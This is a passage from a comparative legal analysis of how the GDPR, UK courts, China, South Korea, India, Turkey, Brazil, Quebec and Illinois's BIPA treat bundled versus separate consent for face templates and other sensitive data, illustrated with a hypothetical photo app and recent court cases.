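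A user could sincerely agree to the photo app's clause without making any statement about the templates that the app computes, because the clause's words, "consent to our use of your photos, including the faces in them", describe a use of photos. The company could argue that anyone who taps the button adopts those words as their own statement, but that statement still wouldn't mention the templates.

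### Could a short, prominent clause be enough?

A company might accept all this and still object that the real problem is long, unreadable terms. Suppose the photo app's terms were five lines long and one line, in bold, read "We will measure the faces in your photos and group them by person." The company could argue that nobody would miss that line, so people shouldn't have to tap a second time to consent.

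The law gives this argument some support. Article 7(2) assumes that people can validly consent in a document that also covers other matters, and it would have little purpose if they never could. For paper contracts, the European Data Protection Board accepts either a consent section that clearly stands out or a separate document. In the Orange Romania case, the CJEU did not rule out consent clauses in contracts either. It held that such a clause does not prove consent if the company has ticked the box, the terms may mislead people about refusing, or refusing requires an extra form. It left the Romanian court to assess whether a signature under several clauses could indicate specific consent.

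A bold line in short terms might well be distinguishable, and it would do a lot to inform people, but it wouldn't let them say no. A user who dislikes the line but still wants the painting has to accept the templates or leave. If they accept, their tap looks the same as one from someone who wants both. Similarly, in Planet49, the CJEU held that the consent was invalid even though an appeal court in Frankfurt had found the cookie text clear enough and thought users would realise they could remove the tick.

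The argument is strongest for an app with a single function. If an app only groups pictures by face, everyone who signs up presumably wants grouping, and refusing consent separately would only mean not using the app. The European Data Protection Board would still object, because it doesn't accept consent given through the same action as agreeing to a contract. However, its guidelines don't bind courts, and none of the three judgments concerned a service like this. A court might accept one tap on a button labelled "Agree and measure faces", particularly if the terms were very short, but a developer has little reason to take that risk when a second box would avoid it.

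The second box adds to what the Board calls "click fatigue." People who see too many requests stop reading them, so the requests no longer work as a warning. Asking only when consent is needed is a better response to this problem than merging the request with the terms, which people are even less likely to read.

### Does it matter what the user was thinking?

Much of the case against bundled consent rests on the suspicion that people accept terms without reading them. In the United Kingdom, the Court of Appeal's decision in *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026) has largely removed a related worry a company might have, that even a well-designed screen would fail to obtain valid consent if a particular user had not understood it.

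RTM, whose name the court withheld, was a problem gambler who used Sky Betting and Gaming between 2017 and 2019. The company placed cookies on his devices, processed his data and sent him targeted marketing. He sued, arguing that this was unlawful and had caused him to gamble and lose more. The High Court ruled in his favour in January 2025. It accepted that his deliberate actions had indicated consent, but found that he had not subjectively consented and that his gambling had impaired his autonomy.

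The Court of Appeal overturned that ruling in April 2026 and held that the test of consent is objective. The company has to prove that the person made a statement or took a clear action that signified agreement, and that the agreement was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. It doesn't have to prove what was in the person's mind, and the person's vulnerability is irrelevant to consent. The company and the UK regulator had both suggested that it might matter if a company knew, or should have known, that a customer was a problem gambler, but the court rejected that too. It sent the case back to the High Court, so RTM's claim is not yet decided.

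According to Guildford, in *The Data Brief*, the court reasoned partly that Parliament was unlikely to have intended a regime "with which it would be impossible for data controllers to comply". That is persuasive, since a website can't examine each visitor's state of mind. The ruling can be reconciled with the CJEU's remark that nothing confirmed that Orange România's customers had "actually read and digested" the clause. The CJEU was looking for outward signs of reading, such as a box that customers tick themselves, and an objective test can take those into account.

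The photo app's clause still fails after the ruling. An objective test is based on what the company told people, what choices it offered them and what they did, and everything wrong with the clause is visible on the screen. Simmons & Simmons' *Data Protection Update* (2026) concludes that the emphasis now falls on the design of the consent process. The barristers' chambers 11KBW, several of whose members appeared in the case, adds that the context includes the structural relationship between the company and the person, so an imbalance of power still counts.

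The ruling is harder to defend when a company knows its users are in distress, as with a companion chatbot that detects signs of depression. The company could obtain valid consent from someone it knows is in no state to weigh the request. But the GDPR also requires processing to be fair, which valid consent doesn't guarantee. In the New Law Journal, Leiu, Corner and Mant write that vulnerability may be relevant to this wider principle of fairness, particularly if the company knew or ought to have known about it. Lewis Silkin's *Consent is objective, not subjective* (2026) likewise warns companies that some of the court's non-binding remarks may have opened up a different line of argument. Courts have yet to decide how much protection this gives people.

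### Falling back on another legal basis

According to the European Data Protection Board, a company can't switch to legitimate interests after users' consent turns out to be invalid, because it has to choose its legal basis before it collects the data and tell people what that basis is. The CJEU sounds more lenient in the Meta judgment, where it observed that processing without valid consent is still justified if it meets another condition in Article 6. The two positions may differ little in practice, because the Court also held that a company can rely on a legitimate interest only if it has informed users of that interest.

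The Board has since addressed AI developers that rely on legitimate interests from the start. According to Simmons & Simmons, it adopted draft guidelines in July 2026 on collecting public web pages to train generative AI. The guidelines don't cover pictures that people upload to an app.

The photo app's company couldn't rely on legitimate interests to process the face templates in any case, because Article 9 has no such exception. Under the Board's approach to the lifestyle app, the company would have to delete the templates and ask users for consent again, this time giving them the option to refuse.

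## What do countries that write separate consent into statute require?

In China, a company may need separate consent in five situations, including when it processes sensitive data. South Korea requires separate consent for sensitive data and regulates how companies present their requests. India, Turkey, Brazil and Quebec have narrower rules that require companies to separate a consent request from other text, other purposes or both. Most of these laws are stricter than the GDPR about how a company asks for consent, but several let companies process sensitive data without consent in cases where the GDPR doesn't.

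### China's five triggers

In DigiChina's translation of the final law, the PIPL requires a controller to obtain separate consent when it:

- processes sensitive personal information (Article 29);
- gives personal information to another controller (Article 23);
- discloses personal information publicly (Article 25);
- uses images or identifying features from cameras in public places for anything other than public security (Article 26);
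- sends personal information out of the country (Article 39).

Four of the five apply to ordinary data too, so a company can't avoid separate consent just by not processing face or health data. If the photo app's company sent portraits to a model provider abroad for restyling, it would normally need separate consent for the transfer, even if the provider never measured a face. The GDPR also regulates transfers abroad, but mainly through contracts and official findings that a country protects data adequately, with consent as a fallback.

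A Chinese consent request must also contain more than a European one. For sensitive data, Article 30 requires the company to explain why the processing is necessary and how it affects the person's rights and interests, neither of which is on the European Data Protection Board's minimum list. For a transfer abroad, the company must tell people who the recipient is and how to exercise their rights against it.

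Under Article 28, a company may process sensitive data only for a specific purpose, when it has sufficient need, and with strict protective measures. If the photo app computed face templates it didn't need for users who only wanted an oil painting, their consent alone wouldn't make the processing lawful, even if the app had asked for it properly.

### What makes consent separate

The PIPL doesn't define separate consent, and companies at first had little guidance. *China Status of Consent for Processing Personal Data* (Paulger and Dorwart, 2022) describes a draft regulation from November 2021 that would have required consent for each item of personal information individually. Read literally, the draft would have made the photo app ask separately about the picture, the face template and the location tag, even if the app used all three for the same album.

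The State Council dropped that approach in the final regulation, which took effect in January 2025. AppInChina's translation, *Regulation on Network Data Security Management* (2024), defines separate consent as specific and clear consent to "a specific handling" of someone's personal information. A company therefore has to ask separately about each activity rather than each item of data, so one question about grouping pictures by face could cover everything the grouping needs. This is close to the European Data Protection Board's position that each purpose should have its own consent.

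Unlike the text of the GDPR, Article 22 of the regulation prohibits companies from frequently asking for consent after someone has clearly refused. An app that shows its face-grouping request at every launch until the user gives in would violate this rule. In serious cases, the authorities can suspend the company's business, fine it up to 1 million yuan, and fine the person directly responsible between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan.

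### The national standard on sensitive data

The most detailed Chinese instructions are in GB/T 45574-2025, the national standard that also lists the categories of sensitive data. According to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New National Standard on Security Requirements for Sensitive Personal Information* (2025), a company should not combine consent for sensitive data with consent for general data. If it uses one type of sensitive data for several purposes or business functions, it should provide a separate consent mechanism for each. The photo app's company would need one consent to group pictures by face and another to train a recognition model on the same templates.

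The company first has to get the user's attention. DLA Piper's *China definition and handling of sensitive personal information helpfully clarified* (2025) lists pop-ups, text messages, animations, voice prompts and redirection to a separate screen among the recommended methods. The user then clicks, selects an option or fills in a form. For data that an app collects continuously, like location during navigation, the standard recommends continuing or periodic reminders, such as a floating window or vibration.

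The standard also accepts a person's "active submission" of data as a way to give separate consent. A chatbot company might argue that users who type in a diagnosis have consented by actively submitting it. This argument is plausible if the company uses the diagnosis only to answer the user's question and explained beforehand how it would process health details. It is a poor argument for using the diagnosis in training, because a different purpose needs its own consent mechanism.

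A company should also collect sensitive data only while someone is using the function that needs it, so the photo app shouldn't measure every face in a library on first launch in case the user later opens the album view. SESEC's *Standard for Security Requirements on Processing of Sensitive Personal Information*, a summary from a European project that follows Chinese standards, adds that companies must not make biometrics the default and must delete biometric data after use. Unless "use" lasts as long as the user keeps the feature on, face grouping is hard to reconcile with the deletion rule, because the app needs stored templates to sort each new picture.

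It is less clear when a click is enough. Article 29 of the PIPL requires separate consent for sensitive data, and written consent only where another law or regulation requires it. Morgan Lewis reads the standard as requiring written consent unless laws or regulations provide otherwise, but the statute should prevail over a voluntary standard. The standard's examples of written consent, which include collecting human genetic material and requesting someone's credit record, also fit the statute better. A developer can probably rely on a click for face templates, although the standard includes a sample written consent form that a cautious company could adapt.

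GB/T 45574-2025 is not binding, but Morgan Lewis reports that Chinese courts have referred to recommended standards when deciding whether a company complied with the law, and that regulators may rely on this one during inspections. Paulger and Dorwart call an earlier voluntary standard, the Personal Information Security Specification of 2020, a de facto requirement for businesses. That specification bars companies from demanding that people authorise collection solely to improve service quality or user experience, or to develop new products. The photo app's company does this when it makes everyone accept the use of their photos to "improve our services".

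The 2020 standard also affects when a company can refuse service. Chinese policy distinguishes a product's core functions from its ancillary ones. A company may turn away people who withhold data needed for a core function, but not people who decline an ancillary one. Paulger and Dorwart give the example of a payment app, where ordinary payment may be a core function and payment by face recognition an ancillary one.

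### What Chinese courts do with bundled consent for faces

The Supreme People's Court addressed face recognition before the PIPL took effect. In one dispute that had drawn wide attention, a law professor bought a zoo membership card that let him in by fingerprint, then sued when the zoo announced it was switching to face recognition. Dentons' *China's Highest Court Clarifies Judicial Rules In Civil Disputes* (2021) reports that he won because the zoo had broken the contract, whose terms it couldn't change unilaterally by notice. The court hearing his case did not decide whether the zoo needed visitors' faces, or whether an authorisation in its standard terms would have been valid.

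The Supreme People's Court's judicial interpretation, which tells lower courts how to apply the law, has answered much of this since August 2021. Under Article 4, a company can't defend itself with a person's consent to face processing if:

- it made the consent a condition of a product or service that doesn't need facial information;
- it bundled the consent with other authorisations;
- it forced the person to consent in some other way, openly or in disguise.

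CMS's *Chinese Supreme Court issues interpretation enhancing face information protection in civil cases* (2021) describes the second case as consent to a "bundled package" of processing activities, which gives the company no lawful basis. This rule is stricter than the GDPR's, because a Chinese court doesn't have to decide whether separate consent was "appropriate" for face data. The photo app's clause would fail because one tap both authorises the use of faces and accepts everything else.

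Under the interpretation, courts can also void a standard clause in terms of service if it gives a company an indefinite, irrevocable or transferable right to process facial information. Apps that host pictures often include a perpetual, irrevocable and sublicensable licence to whatever users upload. Such a licence, even if written for copyright, could be void in China as far as it covers faces.

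According to Garrigues' *China's Supreme People's Court sets rules for facial recognition technology*, a company that is sued has to show that it complied with the law or that an exemption applies, so the plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the consent was defective. Plaintiffs who win can recover reasonable legal and investigation costs, which matters because many plaintiffs in Chinese privacy cases receive only nominal damages. Dentons doubted that the court's interpretation would ease plaintiffs' burden much and expected more from the PIPL, then still a draft. The enacted law does presume that a company is at fault for harm unless it proves otherwise.

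Chinese courts will support housing estate residents who object to face recognition as the only way in and ask the property manager for a reasonable alternative, according to China Justice Observer's *SPC Issues New Rules for Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2021).

### The 2025 face-recognition measures

In June 2025, China extended this right to an alternative beyond housing estates. Under the rules translated in CSET's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), a company can't make face recognition the only way to verify identity if another method would achieve the same purpose. It must offer anyone who refuses a reasonable and convenient alternative. Consent to face processing must be separate, voluntary and fully informed, and the company must make it quick and convenient to withdraw.

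The measures also add a trigger for separate consent that the PIPL lacks. A company must keep facial information on the recognition device and may not send it over the internet unless the person separately consents or another law allows it. If the photo app does all the measuring and matching on the phone, the company needs consent only to group the faces, but uploading the templates to its servers requires separate consent as well.

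The rules apply only to technology that uses faces to identify people. An app that estimates age or repaints a portrait without recognising anyone seems to be outside them, though it may still process personal information under the PIPL. Once a company has stored the facial information of 100,000 people, it must file details of the processing with the provincial internet regulator within 30 working days.

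Article 2 excludes face recognition for research and development or for training algorithms from the measures, but the PIPL still applies, because a regulation of this rank can't suspend it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the exclusion a loophole that "allows apparently unrestricted use" for those purposes, which overstates its effect on Chinese law as a whole. A developer that trains a recognition model on users' selfies doesn't have to keep the faces on the phone, but it still needs a legal basis, and if that basis is consent, the consent has to be separate. From 2026, a different rule covers conversations with companion chatbots.

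### When China doesn't require consent

Article 13 of the PIPL lets companies process personal information without consent when necessary to conclude or perform a contract with the person, to manage staff under lawful labour rules, to fulfil a legal duty, or to respond to a public health incident or another emergency. It also covers reasonable news reporting, reasonable use of information that is already lawfully public, and other cases specified by law. It leaves out legitimate interests, the basis that AI developers in Europe rely on most when they don't ask for consent. Paulger and Dorwart suggest that Chinese regulators may have been uneasy about letting large technology companies be the first to judge whether a purpose is reasonable.

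Article 29 requires separate consent for handling sensitive information and lists no exceptions. But Article 13 makes consent unnecessary when another ground applies, and later rules support the more lenient reading, that these other grounds cover sensitive data too. The 2025 data regulation puts its separate consent requirement for sensitive data in an article about processing based on consent. The face-recognition measures likewise begin their consent rule with the words "where facial information is processed based on individual consent".

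On that reading, which seems the better one, China is more permissive than the EU on an important point. The maker of custom ski goggles, which needs explicit consent in the EU to use a customer's prescription, could rely on the contract in China. The photo app's company could do the same for users who signed up for a photo organiser and wanted their pictures grouped by face, but not for those who came for a painting. Since the text of Article 29 supports the opposite reading, a careful company would still ask for consent.

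The Chinese ground for public information is also broader than its European counterpart. The CJEU requires that people deliberately made their sensitive data public, whereas the PIPL also covers data that somebody else lawfully disclosed. People can still object, and the company needs their consent if the processing has a major influence on their rights and interests. For sensitive data, GB/T 45574-2025 specifies that this consent be separate.

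### South Korea's rules on the request itself

South Korea's PIPA gives people an express right to decide whether and to what extent they consent, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *New Report on Limits of "Consent" in South Korea's Data Protection Law* points out. People can only choose the extent of their consent if the company asks more than one question. Article 22 therefore requires separate consent for different matters, including collecting data, giving it to a third party, using it for a new purpose, processing sensitive information, and marketing.

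The Act's implementing decree, which Prighter reproduces, sets four conditions for consent. People must be able to decide of their own free will, the request must be specific and clear, its wording must be easy to read and understand, and the company must give people a way to indicate clearly whether they consent. A screen whose only button is "I agree" fails the last condition because it gives people no way to indicate that they don't consent.

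The decree also lists "important matters" that a written request must highlight. These include sensitive information, passport numbers, the retention period, the recipients of the data, and the fact that the company may contact the person to sell something. A Korean request must also tell people that they may refuse and describe any disadvantage of refusing. European companies must mention the right to withdraw consent later, but the European Data Protection Board's list doesn't include the consequences of refusing. On the photo app's screen, one sentence would meet the Korean requirement: "If you say no, we will restyle your portraits but won't group your photos by face."

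Article 23 of Korea's Personal Information Protection Act allows sensitive information to be processed only if the person has consented to it separately from any consent to process other data, or if a statute requires or permits it. The PIPC, Korea's privacy regulator, applied the separate-consent rule in 2021 to Scatter Lab, the company behind the chatbot Iruda. Korea's list of sensitive information resembles the GDPR's, according to Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026*. The Korean list covers biometric data used for identification but not ordinary photographs, and it adds criminal history, which the GDPR regulates in a separate article.

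Korean companies can process ordinary data on the basis of a contract or legitimate interests, much as in Europe. For sensitive data, they need either separate consent or a statute that allows the processing, apart from special rules for pseudonymised data in research and statistics. That makes Korea stricter than China, where a contract may be enough, and in some ways stricter than the EU, where Article 9 has nine exceptions besides explicit consent.

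Rules this strict may lead companies to ask for consent to everything, to be safe. PIPA discourages this by requiring them to list the data they process without consent separately from the data they process with it, and to prove, if challenged, that they didn't need consent. The PIPC has also published a manual with real-world examples of service-related uses that need no consent, as MLex's *South Korea's new privacy manual details data use without consent* (2025) reports.

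The PIPC can generally impose penalties of up to 3% of a company's total revenue, and since 2023 the company has had to prove which revenue is unrelated to the violation. Chambers reports that in July 2024 the PIPC penalised a Chinese e-commerce company about 2 billion won (roughly $1.4 million), partly because it had not obtained users' consent to send their data abroad.

### India, Turkey, Brazil and Quebec

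India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 has no category of sensitive data, so the same consent rules apply to a diagnosis and a delivery address. Section 6 requires consent to be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous, and limits it to data necessary for the stated purpose. The Act gives the example of a telemedicine app that asks for access to the user's phone contacts. Even if the user agrees, her consent doesn't cover the contacts, because the app doesn't need them to provide telemedicine.

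The Indian government published the implementing rules in November 2025. Rule 3, which takes effect 18 months later, covers the notice that accompanies the consent request. The notice must itemise the data and state the purpose, and people must be able to understand it without any other information from the company, such as its terms of service.

But section 7 of the Act lets a company use data without consent if someone voluntarily provided it for a specified purpose and has not indicated that they object. This arguably covers someone who uploads a selfie to have it restyled or asks a chatbot about their antidepressant. India therefore protects a health question less than the GDPR does, at least while the company only answers it.

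The Turkish board's February 2026 decision on separating privacy notices from consent texts also prohibits companies from copying another company's texts and from using vague wording, such as merely stating that they process data in accordance with certain articles of the law. CMS reports that the board allowed no transition period, because it considered the decision a clarification of existing duties, and that fines range from about €4,900 to €324,000. The decision does more to separate the two documents than to separate the purposes for which a company seeks consent. A company could give each document its own heading and declaration and still ask for consent to three unrelated things in the consent text. That consent would then have to be ruled invalid for not being specific.

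Article 11 of Brazil's general data-protection law, the LGPD, requires consent to process sensitive data to be "specific and highlighted" and given for specific purposes. This is weaker than requiring separate consent, because a company can highlight a clause inside a contract. Article 8 expressly provides for written consent in a clause that stands out from the others.

Article 11 also has exceptions that the GDPR lacks. One allows processing that is indispensable for preventing fraud and protecting people's security when they identify themselves to an electronic system, unless their fundamental rights prevail. In Brazil, an identity app that checks a face against a stored template could try to rely on this exception. The age-check industry has no comparable exception in Europe, where Spain's data-protection authority fined Yoti over such templates.

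Quebec's rule is the closest to a literal ban on consent clauses in terms of service. Under section 14 of its private-sector privacy act, a company must request consent for each purpose in clear and simple language, and must present a written request separately from any other information. The rule covers ordinary data as well as sensitive data. The company must help people understand the request if they ask, and consent that doesn't comply with the act has no effect. For sensitive data, consent to a new use or to disclosure must also be express. Whether data is sensitive in Quebec can depend on its context as well as its type.

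Quebec relaxes the rule for ordinary data by treating anyone who provides it after receiving the required notice as having consented to the purposes stated in the notice. A company may therefore never need a separate request for the main purpose of its service, but it still needs one for an unrelated use.

### Stricter about the question, looser about when to ask it

The five-line terms of service with one bold line about measuring faces show how these laws differ. Under the GDPR, the company had an arguable case if the app only grouped photos. In China, that case would fail under the Supreme People's Court's interpretation if the same tap authorised anything else. In Korea, consent to measure faces would have to be separate from consent to other processing, and in Quebec the line would have to be moved out of the terms altogether. An Indian company would need a notice that people could understand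 on its own, and a Turkish company would need a separate declaration of consent. Brazil is the only one of these places where the bold type itself would count for much.

Some of these countries let companies process sensitive data without consent in cases where the GDPR does not. China probably lets them rely on a contract, India on the fact that the person volunteered the data, and Brazil on fraud prevention. Of the six, only Korea is clearly as strict as the GDPR on this point. The GDPR is also at least as demanding about what counts as consent, since explicit consent needs an express statement, whereas China's national standard may accept the mere submission of data. The GDPR also requires withdrawing consent to be as easy as giving it, while China's PIPL only requires withdrawal to be convenient.

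| Law | What must be separate | From what | In what form |
|---|---|---|---|
| China (PIPL and the 2025 data regulation) | Consent to process sensitive data, share or publish data, reuse public camera images, or send data abroad | Consent to other processing | Specific and clear consent to one activity; in writing only if another law requires it |
| China (GB/T 45574-2025, voluntary) | Consent for each purpose and business function that uses sensitive data | Consent for general data and for other purposes | A noticeable prompt, then a click, selection or form; active submission may also count |
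| China (face recognition) | Consent to process a face, and to send facial information off the device | All other authorisations | Voluntary and fully informed, with another way to verify identity |
| South Korea (PIPA) | Consent for sensitive data, and for each other matter in Article 22 | Consent to process other data | A clear way to answer yes or no, with sensitive data made to stand out and the effect of refusing explained |
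| India (section 6 and Rule 3) | The notice that accompanies the request | Any other information from the company | Plain language, with the data itemised and the purpose stated; then a clear affirmative action |
| Turkey (2026 decision) | The consent text | The privacy notice | Its own heading and its own declaration, even on the same page |
| Brazil (LGPD, Article 11) | Consent for sensitive data | The surrounding text | Specific and highlighted, for specific purposes |
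| Quebec (section 14) | A written consent request, for each purpose | Any other information | Clear and simple language; express consent for sensitive data |

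## What does US law require?

The United States has no general federal privacy statute, so no nationwide rule requires a company to get separate consent before it measures a face or stores a question about antidepressants. Federal laws cover particular sectors, such as hospitals, banks and online services for young children, and most AI apps fall outside them. State laws fill part of the gap. Illinois requires a written release for biometrics, Texas also has a biometrics law, Washington has a health data law, and about twenty states have general privacy laws with varying rules on sensitive data. Whether the photo app's company needs separate consent depends on where its users live and, in Illinois, on whether the face templates leave the phone.

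### Clicked terms as contracts

American courts usually enforce "clickwrap" terms, which a user accepts by clicking a button, even if the user never read them. In 2020, a federal judge applied this rule to a woman suing Shutterfly, a photo-printing company, under BIPA. ID Tech Wire reported that she had clicked "Accept" when she opened her account in 2015, and the judge held that she had also accepted later revisions to the terms by continuing to order products. She had to take her claim to arbitration, a private procedure that replaces a court case.

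Courts are more doubtful about browsewrap, where a site links to its terms and treats anyone who uses the site as having accepted them. Too Faced, a make-up brand owned by Estée Lauder, had browsewrap terms on the pages a customer visited to try on products virtually. The court refused to send her BIPA claim to arbitration, according to the National Law Review's *Recent BIPA Opinion Illustrates Continued Uncertainty Underlying Core Issues*. The law firm Duane Morris notes that some pages listed the terms at the bottom, among fifteen links to other pages and six to social media.

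Even browsewrap terms can sometimes establish consent to tracking, as well as form a contract. In March 2025, a federal court in Pennsylvania rejected a wiretapping claim over a retailer's use of advertising technology on its website, holding that the shopper had consented through browsewrap terms, according to Donoho and Maatman in *Pennsylvania Federal Court Disposes Of Adtech Class Action Due To Consent*. The GDPR's tests rule out such consent, but in the United States it can be valid unless a statute specifies how a company has to ask, as BIPA does for faces and voices.

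### What BIPA requires, step by step

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), a private company must do three things before it collects a biometric identifier:

1. tell the person in writing that it is collecting or storing the identifier;
2. tell the person in writing the specific purpose, and how long it will collect, store and use the identifier;
3. receive a written release from the person or their legal representative.

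The company must also publish a retention policy. It has to destroy the data once the original purpose for collecting the data has been fulfilled, or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. It needs consent to disclose the data to anyone else, with a few exceptions such as a warrant. It may not sell or otherwise profit from the data, even if the person consents.

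Under the Illinois act, a written release means informed written consent, an electronic signature or, in employment, a release that the employee signs as a condition of the job. Illinois therefore expressly allows employers to require consent to biometrics, which the European Data Protection Board almost never accepts. The act also doesn't prohibit a company from refusing to serve customers who won't sign.

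The legislature amended the act in August 2024 to allow electronic signatures. Until then, as the law firm Benesch points out, courts had avoided deciding whether "written" meant ink on paper. The act now accepts an electronic sound, symbol or process that a person adopts "with the intent to sign the record". A tap can therefore be a signature, but the company may have to show that the person meant to sign a release and not just to reach the next screen.

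BIPA matters more than most privacy laws because individuals can enforce it. A person who wins can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual damages if those are higher, plus lawyers' fees. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that people can sue without showing that the violation harmed them, in a case about an amusement park that took fingerprints from season-pass holders. The court explained that the act gives people "the power to say no by withholding consent" (quoted by the law firm Sidley, 2019). Not having to prove harm avoids a common obstacle to privacy suits in the United States, where courts have long been sceptical of emotional and reputational harm, according to the privacy scholar Hartzog.

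In 2023, the same court held that a new claim arises with every scan. In theory, an employee who clocked in and out by fingerprint for 250 days could then have claimed for 500 violations, or at least $500,000. The 2024 amendment limits each person to one recovery if a company repeatedly collects the same identifier by the same method. In April 2026, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes Illinois, applied the limit to cases already pending when the amendment passed, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). One recovery per person is still a large total for a product with millions of users. Before the amendment, Facebook settled a BIPA case for $650 million. Google agreed to pay $100 million over the tool that groups faces in Google Photos, according to Biometric Update's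 *Settlements mount in Illinois face biometric data privacy lawsuits*.

### Can the release be part of the terms of service?

Unlike the laws of Quebec and Korea, BIPA doesn't expressly require the release to be separate from other text. A company could argue that users give informed consent by electronic signature when they tap to accept terms containing a consent clause. Courts have been unreceptive so far, mainly because the clauses gave people too little information.

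In the closest case, three customers sued Amazon over Voice ID, an optional feature that lets its voice assistant, Alexa, recognise them, even though they had agreed to it during set-up. The set-up screen said that the feature "enables Alexa to learn your voice" and recognise the user on any of their devices. Text at the bottom asked customers to agree to the linked Alexa terms and authorise "the creation, use, improvement, and storage" of their Voice ID, and they tapped "Agree and Continue". The terms added that Amazon used recordings to create "an acoustic model of your voice characteristics".

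Amazon's request is much better than the photo app's because it concerns one feature, appears when the customer turns that feature on, and describes it in ordinary words. Amazon argued that any reasonable customer would have understood it, but in November 2023 the judge let the claim proceed because Amazon had not specifically told customers that it was collecting a voiceprint, a biometric identifier. Maatman and Zmick, in *Illinois Federal Court Allows Amazon “Alexa” Privacy Class Action To Proceed*, report that the judge acknowledged it was "a close call". A footnote in the ruling said that companies need not repeat BIPA's exact words, but Maatman and Zmick, who advise companies, complain that the judge didn't explain what other wording would be enough.

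The ruling found only that the customers had a plausible case, not that Amazon had broken the law. Two years later, the judge allowed them to sue as a class. His opinion, *Gunderson v. Amazon.com* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2025), records Amazon's admission that about 1.18 million users with an Illinois billing address had enrolled in Voice ID. At $1,000 each, that would come to about $1.18 billion.

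Amazon also argues that some customers waived their rights, because two of the named plaintiffs enrolled years after the lawsuit began. The judge said it is unsettled whether waiver is a defence under BIPA. One court in the region has rejected the defence because the act imposes strict liability. Another considered it but found no waiver, because nothing showed that the plaintiff had known he was entitled to written notice and could refuse.

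A federal court in Illinois also refused to dismiss a BIPA claim over a tool for trying on L'Oréal cosmetics. L'Oréal pointed to its privacy policy, which said it might "collect and store your images". According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the court found this inadequate because it didn't mention biometric information or scans of facial geometry. The reasoning follows directly from the act's first step, because a person who knows that a company has their photo may not know that it has measured their face. However, the case is weak authority because the judge gave no written decision.

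The photo app's clause fails for the same reason. It mentions "the faces in them" but no scan, and it doesn't say how long the company will keep the templates. In the five-line terms, the bold line about measuring and grouping faces comes closer. It describes the collection and the purpose, so it would need only the length of storage and perhaps the word "biometric". With those added, an Illinois court might well accept one tap agreeing to the whole document as a written release. None of these rulings forbids it, and the act has no equivalent of the European rule that consent needs a separate action. A separate screen is still safer because it makes the user's intent to sign easier to prove.

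### Terms that take away the lawsuit

Terms of service can defeat a BIPA claim even when they don't contain a valid release. The Shutterfly customer had to arbitrate because she clicked "Accept," whether or not that click satisfied the act's three steps. A choice-of-law clause can go further and remove the statutory right to refuse, even if it doesn't mention faces. Illinois students accused ProctorU, which watches students remotely during exams, of collecting their facial geometry. Inside Class Actions' *Alabama Federal Court Finds Choice of Law Provision Bars BIPA Privacy Lawsuit* (2022) reports that a federal court in Alabama dismissed their BIPA claims because the terms they had accepted required the application of Alabama law.

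In 2024, Photobucket, an old photo-hosting service, emailed people who had long since stopped using it to ask whether they wanted to keep their accounts. Anyone who followed the links, even to delete an account, saw new terms that allowed Photobucket to derive biometric information from their photos for AI. Photobucket claimed the right to sell that information unless users opted out within 45 days. It says it has not used the photos this way.

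In March 2026, a federal court in Colorado ruled that the arbitration clause in Photobucket's new terms bound only one of four plaintiffs, as law professor Goldman describes in *Photobucket’s Attempted TOS Amendment Mostly Fails*. Two former users were not bound because leaving photos in an abandoned account isn't "continued use" of a service. A man who had no account but appeared in photos uploaded by another plaintiff, Niki Hughes, was not bound either. Hughes was bound, although she had last logged in no later than 2011, because the 2006 terms had advised her to check the website periodically for changes and she hadn't opted out. Goldman calls this "wild", and treating silence after 13 years away as consent seems to leave the word with little meaning.

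The court didn't rule on whether Hughes had consented to the biometric use. Under BIPA she almost certainly hadn't, because the law requires a signature and she had only stayed silent. Even with a release, BIPA doesn't allow the sale of biometric data. But an arbitrator will now hear most of her claims before the court returns to the rest of the case.

### Face templates that stay on the phone

BIPA applies only to a company that possesses or collects biometrics. In August 2026, the Seventh Circuit held that possessing or collecting them requires some control over the data. The case concerned a feature almost identical to the photo app's second function. The Gallery app on Samsung phones scans every saved picture for faces, makes a template of each face and groups the pictures that match. Users said they could not turn this off and that Samsung had never asked for a release.

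A district court dismissed the users' case against Samsung, and the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal in *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America* (opinion reproduced by FindLaw). The court reasoned that Samsung supplied a tool, which the people who took the pictures used. It compared the phone to a camera lucida, a prism that helps an artist trace a sitter's face onto paper. The company that sells the prism doesn't control the portraits. The users hadn't alleged that the templates were stored anywhere except on their own devices, or that Samsung could access, change or use them. Samsung's privacy policy said that it "may collect" biometrics, but this didn't show that it had collected the templates.

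The comparison to a camera lucida is a little weak, since a camera lucida doesn't measure faces automatically. An Illinois appeals court had earlier reached a similar result over Apple's fingerprint and face unlocking, but those users could disable the features and delete the data, while Samsung's users said they couldn't. The Seventh Circuit was also predicting how the Illinois Supreme Court would read the act, and that court may disagree. Mayer Brown's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data That Remains* (2026) advises companies to consider keeping biometrics on the device, without company access, and to continue offering notices and consent where feasible. On-device storage may do more for users' security than a consent screen, but it doesn't let them choose whether the phone groups their faces.

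Apple is in a weaker position because it syncs the data to its own servers. Its Photos app finds and crops the faces in each picture, converts them into faceprints of 128 numbers, and sorts the pictures into a "People" album. Illinois users sued in 2020. A judge certified three classes in June 2026, and the Seventh Circuit declined to hear Apple's appeal of the certification. *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans* (Young, 2026) reports that up to $32.5 billion is at stake, which implies 6.5 million people at $5,000 each.

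Both sides asked the judge, Nancy Rosenstengel, to decide the case without a trial. She mostly refused on September 30, 2026, according to *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos* (Rijo, 2026). The parties agree that Apple published no retention policy for the feature, gave no notice and obtained no written consent from any Illinois user, but they dispute whether it had to. *Apple says BIPA does not apply to People album feature* (MLex, 2025) reports Apple's position that the album involves no biometrics and doesn't "know" who anyone is. Apple also says it can't read the synced data because they are end-to-end encrypted, meaning that only the user's devices hold the key.

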